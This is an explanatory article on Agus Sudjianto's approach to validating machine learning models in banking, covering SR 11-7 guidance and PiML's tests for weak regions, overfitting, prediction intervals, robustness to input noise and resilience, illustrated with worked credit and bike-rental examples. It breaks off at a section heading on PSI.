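# Agus Sudjianto on testing machine learning models beyond accuracy

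## Bank model validation and the limits of an average score, 2011 to 2021

Model validation at a bank is the independent checking of a model before and during its use. Banks use models to decide who gets a mortgage or a credit card, to estimate losses and to flag fraud. A growing number are machine learning models, which derive their prediction rules from past cases, whereas older models follow a formula chosen by an analyst. Agus Sudjianto, a former head of model risk at Wells Fargo, argues that people who build machine learning models focus too much on a model's average score and too little on how it fails. He and a small team at the bank created PiML, a free Python toolbox for building and testing models, based on that view and released it in 2022.

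Sudjianto started his career at Ford, where he designed V6 and V8 engines and worked on quality and reliability. Around 2004 he moved to Bank of America, first to improve its processes and later to run quantitative risk. He then directed analytics and modeling at Lloyds Banking Group in Britain. After that he spent more than 11 years at Wells Fargo, where he headed corporate model risk and chaired the model governance committee, according to UNC Charlotte's *SDS Welcomes Agus Sudjianto as the new Executive in Residence* (2024). The university made him executive in residence after he retired from the bank. The same summer, the software company H2O.ai hired him to develop products that test generative AI, as it announced in *H2O.ai Taps Agus Sudjianto to Make GenAI Trustworthy*.

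He traces his vocabulary to the first of these jobs. He told a lending podcast, in GDS Link's *Agus Sudjianto Discusses Democratizing AI, Interpretable Machine Learning, and Lessons from Crises*, that engineers don't design an engine for perfect conditions because it has to survive both a Minnesota winter and the heat of Death Valley. He treats a model the same way. He expects it to fail, and sees the validator's job as making it fail early, measuring how badly it fails and finding the cause. The comparison is useful but limited, because Ford could test an engine in a cold room, but a bank has no sample of the people who will apply for loans in the next recession and has to approximate them with the data it already holds.

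### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* was the governing text for most of Sudjianto's time at Wells Fargo. It is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter. The Federal Reserve issued it on 4 April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026.

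The agencies defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This includes neural networks and even formulas whose inputs are expert opinions, provided the output is quantitative. Model risk is the harm that can follow when people act on a model's output and the output is wrong or misused. A bank can therefore face model risk even with a sound model, if it applies the model to a product or market it wasn't designed for. The bank may do this without noticing, because its customers have changed since the model was built.

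The main remedy in SR 11-7 is "effective challenge," meaning critical analysis by informed people who have no stake in the model and enough standing to get it changed. Sudjianto described Wells Fargo's version at a December 2020 conference, which the monitoring-software company Fiddler AI summarized in *AI in Finance Panel*. The bank had one independent evaluator for every three model developers, and the two groups reported up different chains to avoid conflicts of interest.

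The Federal Reserve divided validation into three core elements. To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators examine whether the model's design, data, variables and assumptions make sense apart from the results. Ongoing monitoring starts when the model goes into use. Staff confirm that it runs as intended and check whether new products, clients or market conditions call for adjusting or replacing it. In outcomes analysis, validators compare the model's predictions with what happened. One form is back-testing, which covers a period that the developers did not use when they built the model.

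A longer attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), gives more detail on testing, and much of it reads like an outline of Sudjianto's later program. The agencies warned that a single test is rarely sufficient. They told developers to identify situations where a model performs poorly or becomes unreliable, and to try extreme inputs. Banks were to check, where appropriate, whether a small change in an input produces an unexpectedly large change in the output, which can indicate an unstable model. The agencies added that reporting a range of outputs can be better than reporting a single number with "spurious precision", and that good results on data the developers had set aside were no substitute for back-testing.

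Eleven years before PiML, bank supervisors had already made it policy that one good score does not validate a model. But they left each bank to choose its tests based on the model's method and complexity, the available data and the size of the risk. An experienced analyst can do much of this testing by hand for a regression with six inputs, while a model with fifty inputs and thousands of interacting rules requires a systematic search for the situations in which it performs poorly.

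### What the usual scores measure

Developers of a machine learning model split their past cases into at least two parts. They fit the model to the training data and then score it on the test data, which they did not use for fitting. They keep the two separate because a flexible model can nearly memorize its training cases, and would then score well on them but badly on new ones. Many developers keep a third part, called the validation set, for choosing the model's settings. The name can be confusing, because this set has little to do with model validation in a bank.

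Most scores are calculated from residuals. A residual is the actual outcome minus the model's prediction for one case. If a model predicts that a house will sell for $300,000 and it sells for $320,000, the residual is $20,000. For loans, analysts usually code a default as 1 and a repaid loan as 0, so if a model gives a borrower a 0.2 probability of default and the borrower defaults, the residual is 0.8.

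Mean squared error is the average of the squared residuals. With actual outcomes y and predictions p for n cases,

MSE = [(y₁ − p₁)² + (y₂ − p₂)² + … + (yₙ − pₙ)²] / n

Squaring gives large misses extra weight: one residual of 10 adds as much as a hundred residuals of 1.

Accuracy is the share of cases that the model classifies correctly once somebody has picked a cutoff, for instance "predict default if the probability is above 0.5". It is easy to understand and can be nearly worthless when the event is rare. Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, worked with mortgage data in which fewer than 1% of cases were defaults. A rule that predicts "no default" for everybody would be more than 99% accurate on such data, and it would never catch a bad loan. (They got round this by drawing a balanced sample, with 8,000 cases of each kind.)

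The AUC (area under the curve) does not require a cutoff. It is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged, even though the bank would then expect half as many defaults.

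These scores first attracted banks to machine learning. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an overview that Sudjianto co-wrote at Wells Fargo, compared two ways of predicting which prime mortgages would get into trouble. A logistic regression, the traditional statistical model, used six variables that the bank's analysts had picked and partly grouped by hand. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, used all 54 available variables without such preparation. On test data, the regression reached an AUC of 0.799 and the forest 0.852, a gain the paper called substantial for this kind of application. Hu and colleagues also wrote that a bank wants to understand a model as well as predict with it, and that achieving both is hard. The two AUC figures alone don't show which borrowers the forest ranks better, or whether it ranks some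 of them worse.

### One average and two groups of borrowers

In a hypothetical example, a bank scores 10,000 borrowers with model A, which classifies 92% of them correctly. For the 500 borrowers who are self-employed and have short credit histories, the model is right only 60% of the time. A developer then proposes model B, which is 93% accurate overall.

| | Borrowers | Model A, correct | Model A, accuracy | Model B, correct | Model B, accuracy |
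|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | 500 | 300 | 60% | 250 | 50% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 8,900 | 93.7% | 9,050 | 95.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,200 | 92% | 9,300 | 93% |

The segment holds 5% of the borrowers but accounts for 200 of model A's 800 errors, a quarter of the total. The 92% figure does not show this. A bank that picks the model with the better average will pick B, which is right only half the time in that segment.

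The arithmetic behind this is a weighted sum. Overall accuracy equals each group's accuracy times its share of the borrowers, added up:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 93.7% ≈ 92%

A model can do very badly on a group with a weight of 0.05 without changing overall accuracy much. If model A's accuracy in the segment fell from 60% to 40%, its overall accuracy would drop by only one point, to 91%. The weights can also change while the model stays the same. If the bank started advertising to the self-employed and the segment grew to 30% of applicants, overall accuracy would fall to about 83.6%, even if accuracy within each group held steady.

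Small groups can also produce bad scores by luck. With 500 borrowers and an observed accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so chance does not explain the gap from 93.7%. With 20 borrowers, the margin would be about 21 points. A validator who looks through hundreds of groups that small will find some with alarming scores even if the model has no real weakness.

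The mortgage study by Sudjianto and Zhang gives real figures of this kind, which need the same care in interpretation. They trained a small neural network with an accuracy of 75.77% and an AUC of 0.843 on test data. This type of network divides borrowers into regions, 62 in this case, and applies a separate linear equation in each. In the largest regions, the AUC within each region ranged from 0.579 to 0.791, always below the overall figure.

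Part of that gap would exist even with a good model, because the overall AUC includes many easy comparisons between very safe and very risky borrowers, and those comparisons disappear within a region of similar borrowers. The lowest value, 0.579, also comes from a region of 155 cases in which only about ten borrowers did not default, too few for a firm estimate. When Sudjianto and Zhang merged the 62 regions into three and refitted the equations, the AUC on test data rose by 0.007, which suggests that most of the original divisions were unnecessary. But the AUC was still much higher in the largest merged region, at 0.831 across 5,602 cases, than in a region of 747 cases, 90% of them defaults, where it was 0.680. The overall AUC does not show that the refitted model was noticeably worse at ranking borrowers within this high-risk group.

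### Sudjianto's position before PiML

At the December 2020 panel, Sudjianto said data scientists had focused on model performance and on AutoML, software that automatically tries many models and keeps the one that scores best. He called that focus "very dangerous" for a bank. His team began with the purpose of the model, what could go wrong and how much risk the bank was willing to take. They then worked backward through the possible causes of a wrong prediction, from the data to the modeling framework to the training.

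According to Fiddler AI's summary, Sudjianto said that testing was one of the biggest gaps at banks in 2020. People discussed robustness testing and counterfactual testing (changing an input to see how the prediction would have differed), but he thought this work was still academic and did not scale to a real bank. He wanted institutions to train the machine learning equivalent of reliability and safety engineers, and to give them tools that detect failures ahead of time. Sudjianto ran one bank's model risk department and Fiddler sells monitoring tools, so neither was neutral about the need. Still, his view explains PiML fairly well, because his team had built it to address this gap about sixteen months later.

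His other demand was interpretability, meaning that a person can see from the model's own structure how each input changes the prediction. In an April 2021 talk for Iowa State University's *Theoretical and Applied Data Science Seminar* (2021), he presented interpretability and robustness as the means of anticipating model failures, and argued that a self-explanatory model is also easier to test for robustness. The pairing makes sense because outcome testing can identify a group of borrowers for whom the model fails, and a validator who can read the model then has a chance of finding out why.

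In the abstract of a later talk, University of Georgia's *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications in Banking*, Sudjianto gave the reason why he considered standard performance testing "insufficient". A score on randomly chosen test data is a fair forecast only if future cases resemble past ones, and models in use meet conditions that change. He listed what testing has to uncover instead, and the list comes to four questions:

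- Where is the model weak? The segment of 500 borrowers is the kind of answer a validator hopes to find.
- How uncertain are its predictions? Two applicants may both get a default probability of 10%, one of them resembling thousands of past borrowers and the other almost none.
- Does noise upset it? If an applicant's recorded income is off by 2%, the decision should rarely flip.
- Does a changed population upset it?

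Jacob Kosoff, who headed model risk at Regions Bank, described such a change to the December 2020 panel. The most predictive variable in card fraud models was whether the customer had presented the physical card. In February and March 2020, customers moved most or all of their shopping online because of the pandemic, and the models suddenly flagged high levels of fraud.

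## Finding weak regions, overfitting and unreliable predictions with PiML, 2022 to 2023

Sudjianto's team launched PiML on 4 May 2022 with clickable panels for people who write little code. They added functions for programmers in June, classic statistical models in July and further tests in October, according to the release notes in PiML's *An integrated Python toolbox for interpretable machine learning*. Version 0.5 came out on 4 May 2023 with a user guide, and version 0.6 followed on 1 December 2023.

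The toolbox trains models that a person can understand, and it also tests models of any kind. In *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Validation*, Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain that the tests need only a model's data and predictions. A bank can therefore test a model it bought from a vendor without seeing how it works inside. The team cites earlier software that looks for weaknesses, including Slice Finder, which Yeounoh Chung and colleagues presented in 2019.

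### WeakSpot

PiML's WeakSpot test looks for groups like the 500 self-employed borrowers with short credit histories, for whom a model did badly despite a good average score. The validator chooses one or two features, and the software divides the cases into segments by those features' values. It then scores the model in each segment and keeps the segments that score worse than a threshold and contain enough cases.

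By default, a segment needs at least 20 cases and the threshold ratio is 1.1. For scores where higher is better, the software divides the overall score by 1.1, so an overall AUC of 0.8 gives a threshold of 0.727 (the user guide misprints this as 0.723). For errors, it multiplies by 1.1, so an overall mean squared error of 0.8 gives a threshold of 0.88.

The same ratio can be strict or lax depending on the score. For squared error, a segment only has to be 10% worse than average to count as weak. For accuracy, the leeway grows as the model improves:

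| Overall accuracy | Threshold | Overall error rate | Error rate a segment can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.7% | 20% | 27.3% |
| 92% | 83.6% | 8% | 16.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 1% | 10% |

At its default setting, WeakSpot will not flag a segment where a model with 99% accuracy is wrong ten times as often as it is on average. This matters for rare events such as mortgage defaults, where almost any model is 99% accurate.

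*WeakSpot*, the PiML user guide's page on this test, describes two ways of dividing the data. By default, the software divides a feature's range into ten bins of equal width. With two features, it bins the cases by the first and then bins each group by the second. It merges neighboring bins if they are all weak. Bins of equal width can hold very different numbers of cases. If incomes in the data run up to $2 million, nearly all borrowers land in the first bin, and some of the top bins may hold too few people to count.

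Fixed edges can also split a weak group in two. Suppose a model is right for only 60% of borrowers who spend between 48% and 52% of their income on debt, but for 90% of all others. If borrowers are spread evenly across debt levels, half of the weak group falls in the 40% to 50% bin and half in the 50% to 60% bin. The model's accuracy is then 84% in both bins, and neither falls below the threshold of about 81%.

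Alternatively, the software can use the errors to set the segment edges. It calculates an error for each case, such as the squared residual or whether the model was right. It then fits a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, to predict those errors. The tree is at most three questions deep, so it produces at most eight segments. Such a tree could place its cuts near 48% and 52% and isolate the weak group.

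Tree slicing requires an additive metric, one calculated by summing or averaging a value for each case. Mean squared error and accuracy qualify, but AUC does not, because it is calculated from pairs of borrowers and the tree needs a value to predict for each borrower. The tree cuts where errors happen to be high in the sample, so its worst segment will tend to look worse than it is. A validator can correct for this by rescoring the segment on cases that the tree did not use.

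### Five weak regions in the Taiwan credit data

In the guide's worked example, a model predicts which credit card clients will default. The data, described in PiML's *Example TaiwanCredit HighCode*, cover 30,000 clients in Taiwan from April to September 2005. The model, XGB2, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees that each use at most two features. PiML's *Accuracy* reports an accuracy of 0.8219 on the training data and 0.8290 on the test data.

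The developers sliced the test data by PAY_1, the client's repayment status in the most recent month. They had to specify the test data because WeakSpot scores the training data by default. They raised the minimum segment size to 100 and kept the ratio at 1.1, which put the threshold at about 0.75. WeakSpot found one weak region. When they added PAY_2, the status one month earlier, it found five, one of which had 191 test cases and 800 training cases.

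These clients may be hard for any model to predict, not just XGB2. If half the clients in a segment default and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the rest, the best possible model will be right about half the time. PiML's developers list poor data, overfitting, an unsuitable algorithm and too simple a model as possible causes of a weak region, but the test does not show which one is responsible. One way to find out is to train a different model or add a feature and see whether performance on the segment improves.

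### Arbitrary bins and chance findings

ValidMind, a company that sells software for model risk management, offers a similar test that also divides features into bins, then checks accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score in each. Precision is the share of predicted defaults that do default, recall is the share of defaults that the model catches, and F1 combines the two. ValidMind acknowledges in *WeakspotsDiagnosis* that the choice of bins can be arbitrary and may hide differences within a bin, that the result depends heavily on the thresholds, and that the test does not suggest how to improve the model.

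Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, want a bank to set thresholds by starting with the model's purpose and what could go wrong, making those risks measurable, and only then deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under this approach, a lender would derive its threshold from the cost of a wrong decision. This is sensible, but it means that a validator who leaves the ratio at 1.1 has skipped the reasoning needed to justify that threshold.

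A more serious problem is that a segment can look weak by chance. Suppose the true accuracy in a segment equals the Taiwan model's average of 82.9%. If the segment has 20 cases, the default minimum, its measured accuracy will fall below the threshold about a quarter of the time. With 100 cases, this happens about 3% of the time. A validator who slices 20 features into ten bins each looks at 200 segments, and trying every pair of features adds 19,000 more. If each segment held 100 cases, she could expect around 570 false alarms from a model with no weak regions.

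WeakSpot's results table has no margins of error, but it lists the training score beside the test score. A segment that is weak in both samples is less likely to be a fluke. Testing the suspicious segments on a later batch of data would be a better check.

The test can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real weakness that involves three features, because PiML's developers limit it to two. Suppose another model is 92% accurate overall but right only half the time for borrowers who are self-employed, have short credit histories and have nearly used up their credit limits. If these borrowers are a tenth of the self-employed with short histories, and the model is right for 92% of the others, its accuracy for the two-feature segment is 87.8%, which is above the threshold of 83.6%. Slicing by a third feature would expose the problem, but it would divide a test set of 6,000 cases into 1,000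 segments, with an average of six cases in each.

### Where a model overfits

A model may memorize only some kinds of training cases. PiML's Overfit test uses the same equal-width bins as WeakSpot and compares the training and test scores in each.

The example uses about 17,000 hourly counts of rented bikes from a bike rental system. Between 7 and 9 in the morning, XGB2 had a mean squared error of 0.0156 on training data and 0.0171 on test data, measured on rescaled counts. PiML's *Overfit* identifies this as the most significant overfit region. The gap between the two errors was 0.0015, above the limit of about 0.0004.

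The developers define that limit in two ways. In the list of settings, a ratio of 1.1 means that test performance is 10% worse than training performance. In a later example, a ratio of 1.05 means that a segment's gap is more than 1.05 times the model's average gap. The morning error is 9.6% higher on test data, so the first rule would not flag it at the default ratio of 1.1. The second would flag it if the average gap is just under 0.0004, as the stated limit suggests. The second rule is also odd for a model like the one in the Taiwan example, which did slightly better on test data than on training data and so has no average shortfall to multiply.

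ValidMind uses a fixed gap of 0.04 by default for both AUC and squared error. None of the bike segments would come close to that gap. ValidMind's *OverfitDiagnosis* warns that the default needs tuning and that the test can miss subtler overfitting. A fixed threshold can be a poor fit for some metrics, such as squared error on rescaled counts.

A model with an overfit region may still be worth using. PiML's *Comparison for Regression* compares XGB2 with a linear model and with XGB7, whose trees are up to seven splits deep. XGB7 overfitted the most but had the lowest error on test data. A bank that rejected it because of the gap between its training and test error would lose accuracy on new cases. Developers can use the gap to see that the training score is too optimistic and to find where to simplify the model or collect more data.

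### Prediction intervals and what 90% coverage means

WeakSpot and Overfit deal with errors that have already happened. The reliability test concerns how far off the next prediction might be. For a model that predicts a number, PiML puts an interval around each prediction using a method called split conformal prediction. DEEL's *Theory overview*, from a research project on dependable machine learning, sets out the basic version:

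1. Fit the model on the training data and set aside n other cases, known as the calibration set.
2. For each calibration case, calculate an error score. The simplest is the absolute residual, R = |y − p|, where y is the outcome and p the prediction.
3. Choose the error rate α, for example 0.1 for intervals that should contain 90% of outcomes. Take the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of the scores and call it δ.
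4. For a new case, the interval runs from p − δ to p + δ.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the quantile is 0.9 × 100/99, which picks out the 90th smallest score. If the new case is drawn in the same way as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds regardless of how the model works or how the errors are distributed.

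Because δ is one number, the basic version gives every case an interval of the same width. PiML must use a different score, because in PiML's *Reliability* the developers plot interval width against the hour of the day and use it to separate reliable cases from unreliable ones, which would be pointless if all the widths were equal. They don't name the score in that example. DEEL describes two common choices that would produce intervals of different widths. One divides each residual by an estimate of the usual error for similar cases. The other starts from a model that predicts a low and a high value for each case, then widens or narrows the range until it covers enough outcomes.

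For XGB2 on the bike data, with a coverage target of 90%, actual coverage was 0.9014 and the average bandwidth was 0.2231. Bandwidth is the better guide to the model's quality, because conformal prediction produces about 90% coverage even for a bad model by making its intervals wider. When the developers compared the three bike models, all had coverage close to 90%, and XGB7 had the narrowest intervals.

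Coverage is also an average, with the weakness of every other average in this subject. If the intervals contain 70% of outcomes for a tenth of the cases and 92.2% for the rest, overall coverage is

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 92.2% ≈ 90%

The bank would see the promised coverage overall, even though its intervals missed the true value three times in ten for one group. Without further assumptions, no method can use a finite sample to guarantee exact coverage for every possible set of feature values, so researchers have looked for ways to detect or limit the failures. In *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi studies approximate coverage guarantees within groups of interest.

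In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict where intervals fail. They build the intervals with half of the data. For each case in the other half, they record whether the interval contained the outcome, then train a second model to predict this from all the features. They repeat the procedure with five random splits and average the results. This gives an estimated coverage for every case, which they summarize as the average distance from the target coverage. In the example above, a perfect estimate would give a distance of about 0.04, half of it from the group with too little coverage and half from the group with slightly too much.

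This resembles PiML's tree slicing, but without the limit of two features. Zhou and colleagues argue that checks based on a few bins can miss failures that depend on several features together. However, their method uses up half the data, and they acknowledge that in general the coverage may be as hard to learn as the full distribution of outcomes. A validator would therefore need some reason to trust the second model.

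The other limit is that the method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. Lending data usually violate this assumption, because a bank calibrates on past borrowers and predicts for future ones. The online textbook chapter *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty for Credit Scores* warns that supervisors will rightly treat coverage claims from time-ordered data as overstated. PiML's own check can't reveal this problem, because it measures coverage on a random 40% of the test set, which by design resembles the remaining cases.

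### Probabilities of default

Intervals of this kind make little sense for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a loan defaults. For classifiers, PiML's *Comparison for Classification* defines the bandwidth as √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The bandwidth is largest, at 0.5, when the predicted probability is 50%, and falls to 0.3 when it is 10%.

This formula uses only the model's own prediction, so two applicants with the same predicted probability get the same bandwidth, however many or few past borrowers resemble them. An overconfident model will also look more certain than a cautious one. Validators therefore have to check whether the probabilities match observed outcomes, a property called calibration (the calibration set in conformal prediction is a separate idea).

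PiML draws a reliability diagram by sorting cases into ten bins by predicted probability and plotting the observed default rate for each bin. If the model predicts a default probability near 10% for the borrowers in a bin but 20% of them default, the bin's point lies well above the diagonal line, where predicted and observed rates are equal.

The Brier score condenses the comparison into one number. It is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. Baeldung, a site of computer science tutorials, shows how it splits into two parts:

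Brier = Σ w(t) × (π(t) − t)² + Σ w(t) × π(t) × (1 − π(t))

Here w(t) is the share of cases that received the probability t, and π(t) is the share of those cases that defaulted. The first sum measures miscalibration, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains within each group. If the model gives every borrower a 10% probability of default and 20% of them default, the score is 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, of which only 0.01 comes from miscalibration.

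XGB2 had a Brier score of 0.1319 on the Taiwan test data, almost the same as its 0.1316 on the training data. The small gap suggests little overfitting, but the overall score does not show how well calibrated the model is. WeakSpot can also search for segments with a high Brier score, but it will tend to pick groups whose default rates are closer to 50%, even if the model's probabilities for them are right.

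*Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation*, another chapter of the online textbook, describes a lender whose default rate rises from 2% to 4% in a mild recession while its model ranks borrowers as well as before. The AUC stays flat, but the reliability diagram rises above the diagonal in every bin. The chapter also says the Brier score would jump, which is true, but mainly because defaults have become more common. If the model gave every borrower a 2% probability of default, the score would rise from 0.0196 to 0.0388, and miscalibration would account for only 0.0004 of the increase.

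## Testing against noisy inputs and changed populations, 2022 to 2024

WeakSpot and the reliability test use the test data as it stands, while two further tests in PiML alter it. The robustness test adds small errors to the inputs, and the resilience test changes which cases count toward the score. Sudjianto and Zhang place both kinds of test under outcome analysis, alongside the search for weak regions.

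### Adding noise to the inputs

The validator sets a noise level, called λ. The software then works through three steps, which PiML's *Robustness* describes:

1. Change the inputs of every test case from x to x + Δx.
2. Run the model on the changed inputs.
3. Score the new predictions against the original outcomes.

It repeats this ten times with fresh noise and plots the ten scores at each noise level. A model is more robust if its score worsens less as the noise grows.

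By default, the noise for a numerical feature comes from N(0, λ² var(x)), a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation λ times the feature's own. If incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000 and λ is 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of $4,000, and about two-thirds of incomes change by less than $4,000.

This works badly for skewed features. The guide gives the example of a feature with the values 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50. Their standard deviation is 19, almost entirely because of the three large ones. With λ at 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.9, which hardly affects the 50 but turns the 1 into a negative number about three times in ten.

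PiML can instead add the noise to a value's rank. It converts each value to a quantile, adds uniform noise between −0.5λ and 0.5λ, and converts the result back to a value. In the guide's example, the last of the 3s has a quantile of 0.7. Noise of 0.12 moves it to 0.82. The nearest available quantile is 0.8, so the 3 becomes 40, the value at that quantile.

The new value always occurs in the data, so the noise never produces a negative income or 1.2 children. But where the data has a gap, a small change in rank can cause a very large change in value. The same noise would leave the 3 at quantile 0.5 unchanged. Noise of 0.12 requires a λ of at least 0.24, which is high, but in a large dataset the cases next to a gap can cross it at almost any λ.

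For a categorical feature, PiML selects each case with probability λ and redraws its category in proportion to how common each category is. If 30% of cases are in category A, 30% in B and 40% in C, and λ is 0.3, only about 20% of cases change, because some redraws return the original category.

A validator can also restrict the test to the 30% of cases with the largest residuals. In the guide's bike rental example, performance is much worse on these cases than on the full test set. That would be true even without noise, because PiML selects the cases for their large errors, so only the further decline as the noise grows is informative.

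### When the true outcome would change too

The test assumes that the outcome stays the same when the inputs change. This is right if the noise represents recording errors, since a clerk who types $52,000 instead of $50,000 does not affect whether the borrower repays. But if the borrower's income really changes, the risk may change too, and a good model should change its prediction. The jump from 3 to 40 could easily be a real change. If the feature is the number of days a payment is late, lenders would expect a borrower who is 3 days late to behave differently from one who is 40 days late.

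The assumption also penalizes accurate models. Suppose every house sells for exactly $200 per square foot and a model has learned this rule. If floor areas have a standard deviation of 500 square feet and λ is 0.1, the noise raises the model's typical error from zero to $10,000. A model that predicts the average price for every house has a typical error of $100,000, but noise doesn't increase it. Judged only by how much the error grows, the useless model is more robust. Validators therefore have to check how large the error is as well as how much it grows. They should also add noise only to features that a bank might record wrongly, and PiML lets them choose the features.

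### Making boosted trees more robust

Sudjianto's group also looked for ways to improve models that do badly on this test. *Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization* (Cui, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2023) begins with a case in which clean test data did not reveal overfitting from extra trees. In a boosted-tree model, the learning rate controls how much each new tree contributes. On California house prices, the test error of a model with a low learning rate did not rise as the model became more complex. When the researchers added noise to each feature, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of the feature's own, the error fell at first and then rose with complexity.

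Their remedy uses the fact that each tree sorts a case into one of its end points, or leaves, and each leaf adds a fixed amount to the prediction. If φₖ is 1 when a case falls in leaf k and 0 otherwise, the whole model is a linear equation:

prediction = b₀ + b₁φ₁ + b₂φ₂ + … + bₚφₚ

This coding of leaves as zeros and ones is the one-hot encoding in the paper's title. The researchers keep the leaves but re-estimate the amounts b with a penalty on large values. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of their squares, and lasso the sum of their absolute values. When noise pushes a case over a tree's dividing line, the prediction jumps by the difference between two leaf amounts, so smaller amounts tend to produce smaller jumps.

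Cui and colleagues tried this on three datasets: 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, 20,640 California districts and the hourly bike rental counts. They trained on 80% of each, tested on the rest and repeated the noise five times. These are some of their mean squared errors for California:

| Model | No noise | 2% noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost without penalties | 0.154 | 0.202 | 0.324 |
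| XGBoost with its own penalties | 0.155 | 0.201 | 0.316 |
| Refitted, medium ridge penalty | 0.155 | 0.194 | 0.295 |
| Refitted, large ridge penalty | 0.170 | 0.201 | 0.287 |
| Refitted, large lasso penalty | 0.179 | 0.211 | 0.305 |

Compared with plain XGBoost, the medium ridge penalty cut the error under 5% noise by 9% and barely raised the error on clean data. The large penalty cut the error under noise by 11% but raised the error on clean data by 10%. It is worth using only if the inputs really are that noisy, which a bank would have to check by measuring its recording errors.

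On the bike data, the gains were tiny. With 10% noise, the error fell from 0.349 for plain XGBoost to 0.342 for the large ridge penalty. The researchers write that refitted models with larger penalties "always" beat the regularized XGBoost under noise, but their results include exceptions. On the California data at 2% noise, the large lasso penalty had an error of 0.211, against 0.201 for the regularized XGBoost.

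On the wing data, whether refitting improved robustness depends on how robustness is measured. With 5% noise, plain XGBoost's error rose from 0.032 to 0.156, about five times as high. The error of the refitted model with a small ridge penalty rose from 0.020 to 0.120, six times as high. By the ratio, refitting made the model less robust, but the refitted model's error rose by less in absolute terms and was lower at every noise level.

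All three datasets have numerical outcomes. Cui and colleagues left the theory for yes-or-no outcomes, such as default, to future work.

### Choosing the noise

Other members of Wells Fargo's model risk department examined how much the result depends on the kind of noise. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, measured how far the predictions themselves move, without reference to the outcomes. If p is the original prediction for a case and p₁ to p_K are the predictions after K rounds of noise, its volatility is

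√{[(p₁ − p)² + … + (p_K − p)²] / K}

They averaged this over all cases. The measure distinguishes a model that is unstable from one that was wrong to begin with, while PiML's score combines the two problems. Changes in prediction still count against a model, so the flat house-price model would again score best.

They compared a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network on the Taiwan credit data, using 100 rounds of noise at 5% of each feature's standard deviation. For the numerical features, the average volatility was:

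| Model | Independent noise | Correlated noise | Correlated noise, scaled to local spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.378 | 0.422 | 0.118 |
| Boosted trees | 0.456 | 0.521 | 0.159 |
| Neural network | 0.426 | 0.499 | 0.149 |

PiML adds independent noise by default, which might raise a client's August bill and lower the September one, whereas correlated noise tends to move both in the same direction, as real bills do. Independent noise understated the volatility by 10% to 15% here because opposite movements partly cancel out. Scaling the noise to the spread of nearby values, so that clients' values change less in crowded ranges, cut the volatility figures by about 70%. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the validator states how she made the noise.

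The order of the models stayed the same across all three columns but changed when the researchers also altered sex, education and marital status. The neural network then became the least stable because it relied on those features more than the other models did.

Prakash R and colleagues were wary of altering categories at all. Redrawing them by frequency, as PiML does, can make a large change, such as turning a man into a woman, or produce a Sunday that is also a working day. They allowed only combinations that occur in the training data and favored moves between categories with similar default rates. University graduates defaulted 23.5% of the time and high school graduates 25.6%, so a move between those two counts as small, unlike a move to the "others" category, which had a rate of 7.7%.

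The type of noise can also affect whether the test finds a difference between models. In *Towards a framework on tabular synthetic data generation* (2024), a boosted model with one-split trees and one with two-split trees differed little in robustness under raw noise, but the simpler model was more robust under quantile noise.

To explain why the boosted trees were volatile for some features in the Taiwan data, the Wells Fargo researchers plotted the average prediction against each of those features. A single steep slope may reflect a real change in risk, but the line for the size of the latest bill was jagged and changed direction several times within a small range, which is harder to defend. They still preferred the boosted trees overall because the model had the best AUC on test data, 0.778 against 0.745 for the linear model, and still had the best AUC after they added noise.

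### Four ways to choose a harder population

The resilience test leaves the inputs alone. It scores the model on a selected part of the test data, as a stand-in for a population that has changed. PiML's *Resilience* offers four ways to select it:

| Method | Cases selected | Same cases for every model? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst sample | Those with the largest absolute residuals | No |
| Hard sample | Those that a separate model ranks as most difficult | Yes |
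| Outer sample | Those farthest from the average of the training data | Yes |
| Worst cluster | The group of similar cases with the worst score | No |

The hard-sample method uses two extra models. PiML trains an XGBoost model, XGB-A, on the training data and marks the 30% of test cases on which it does worst. PiML then trains a second model, XGB-B, to predict from the features which cases were marked, and ranks the cases by the predicted probability.

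To find the worst cluster, the software sorts the training cases into up to ten groups of cases with similar features, then scores the model on the test cases in each group. The groups don't depend on the model, but the worst group can differ from one model to another.

Two models' scores are hard to compare if they come from different cases. A bank choosing between the models learns more from the hard or outer sample, where both make predictions for the same borrowers.

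### What PSI adds

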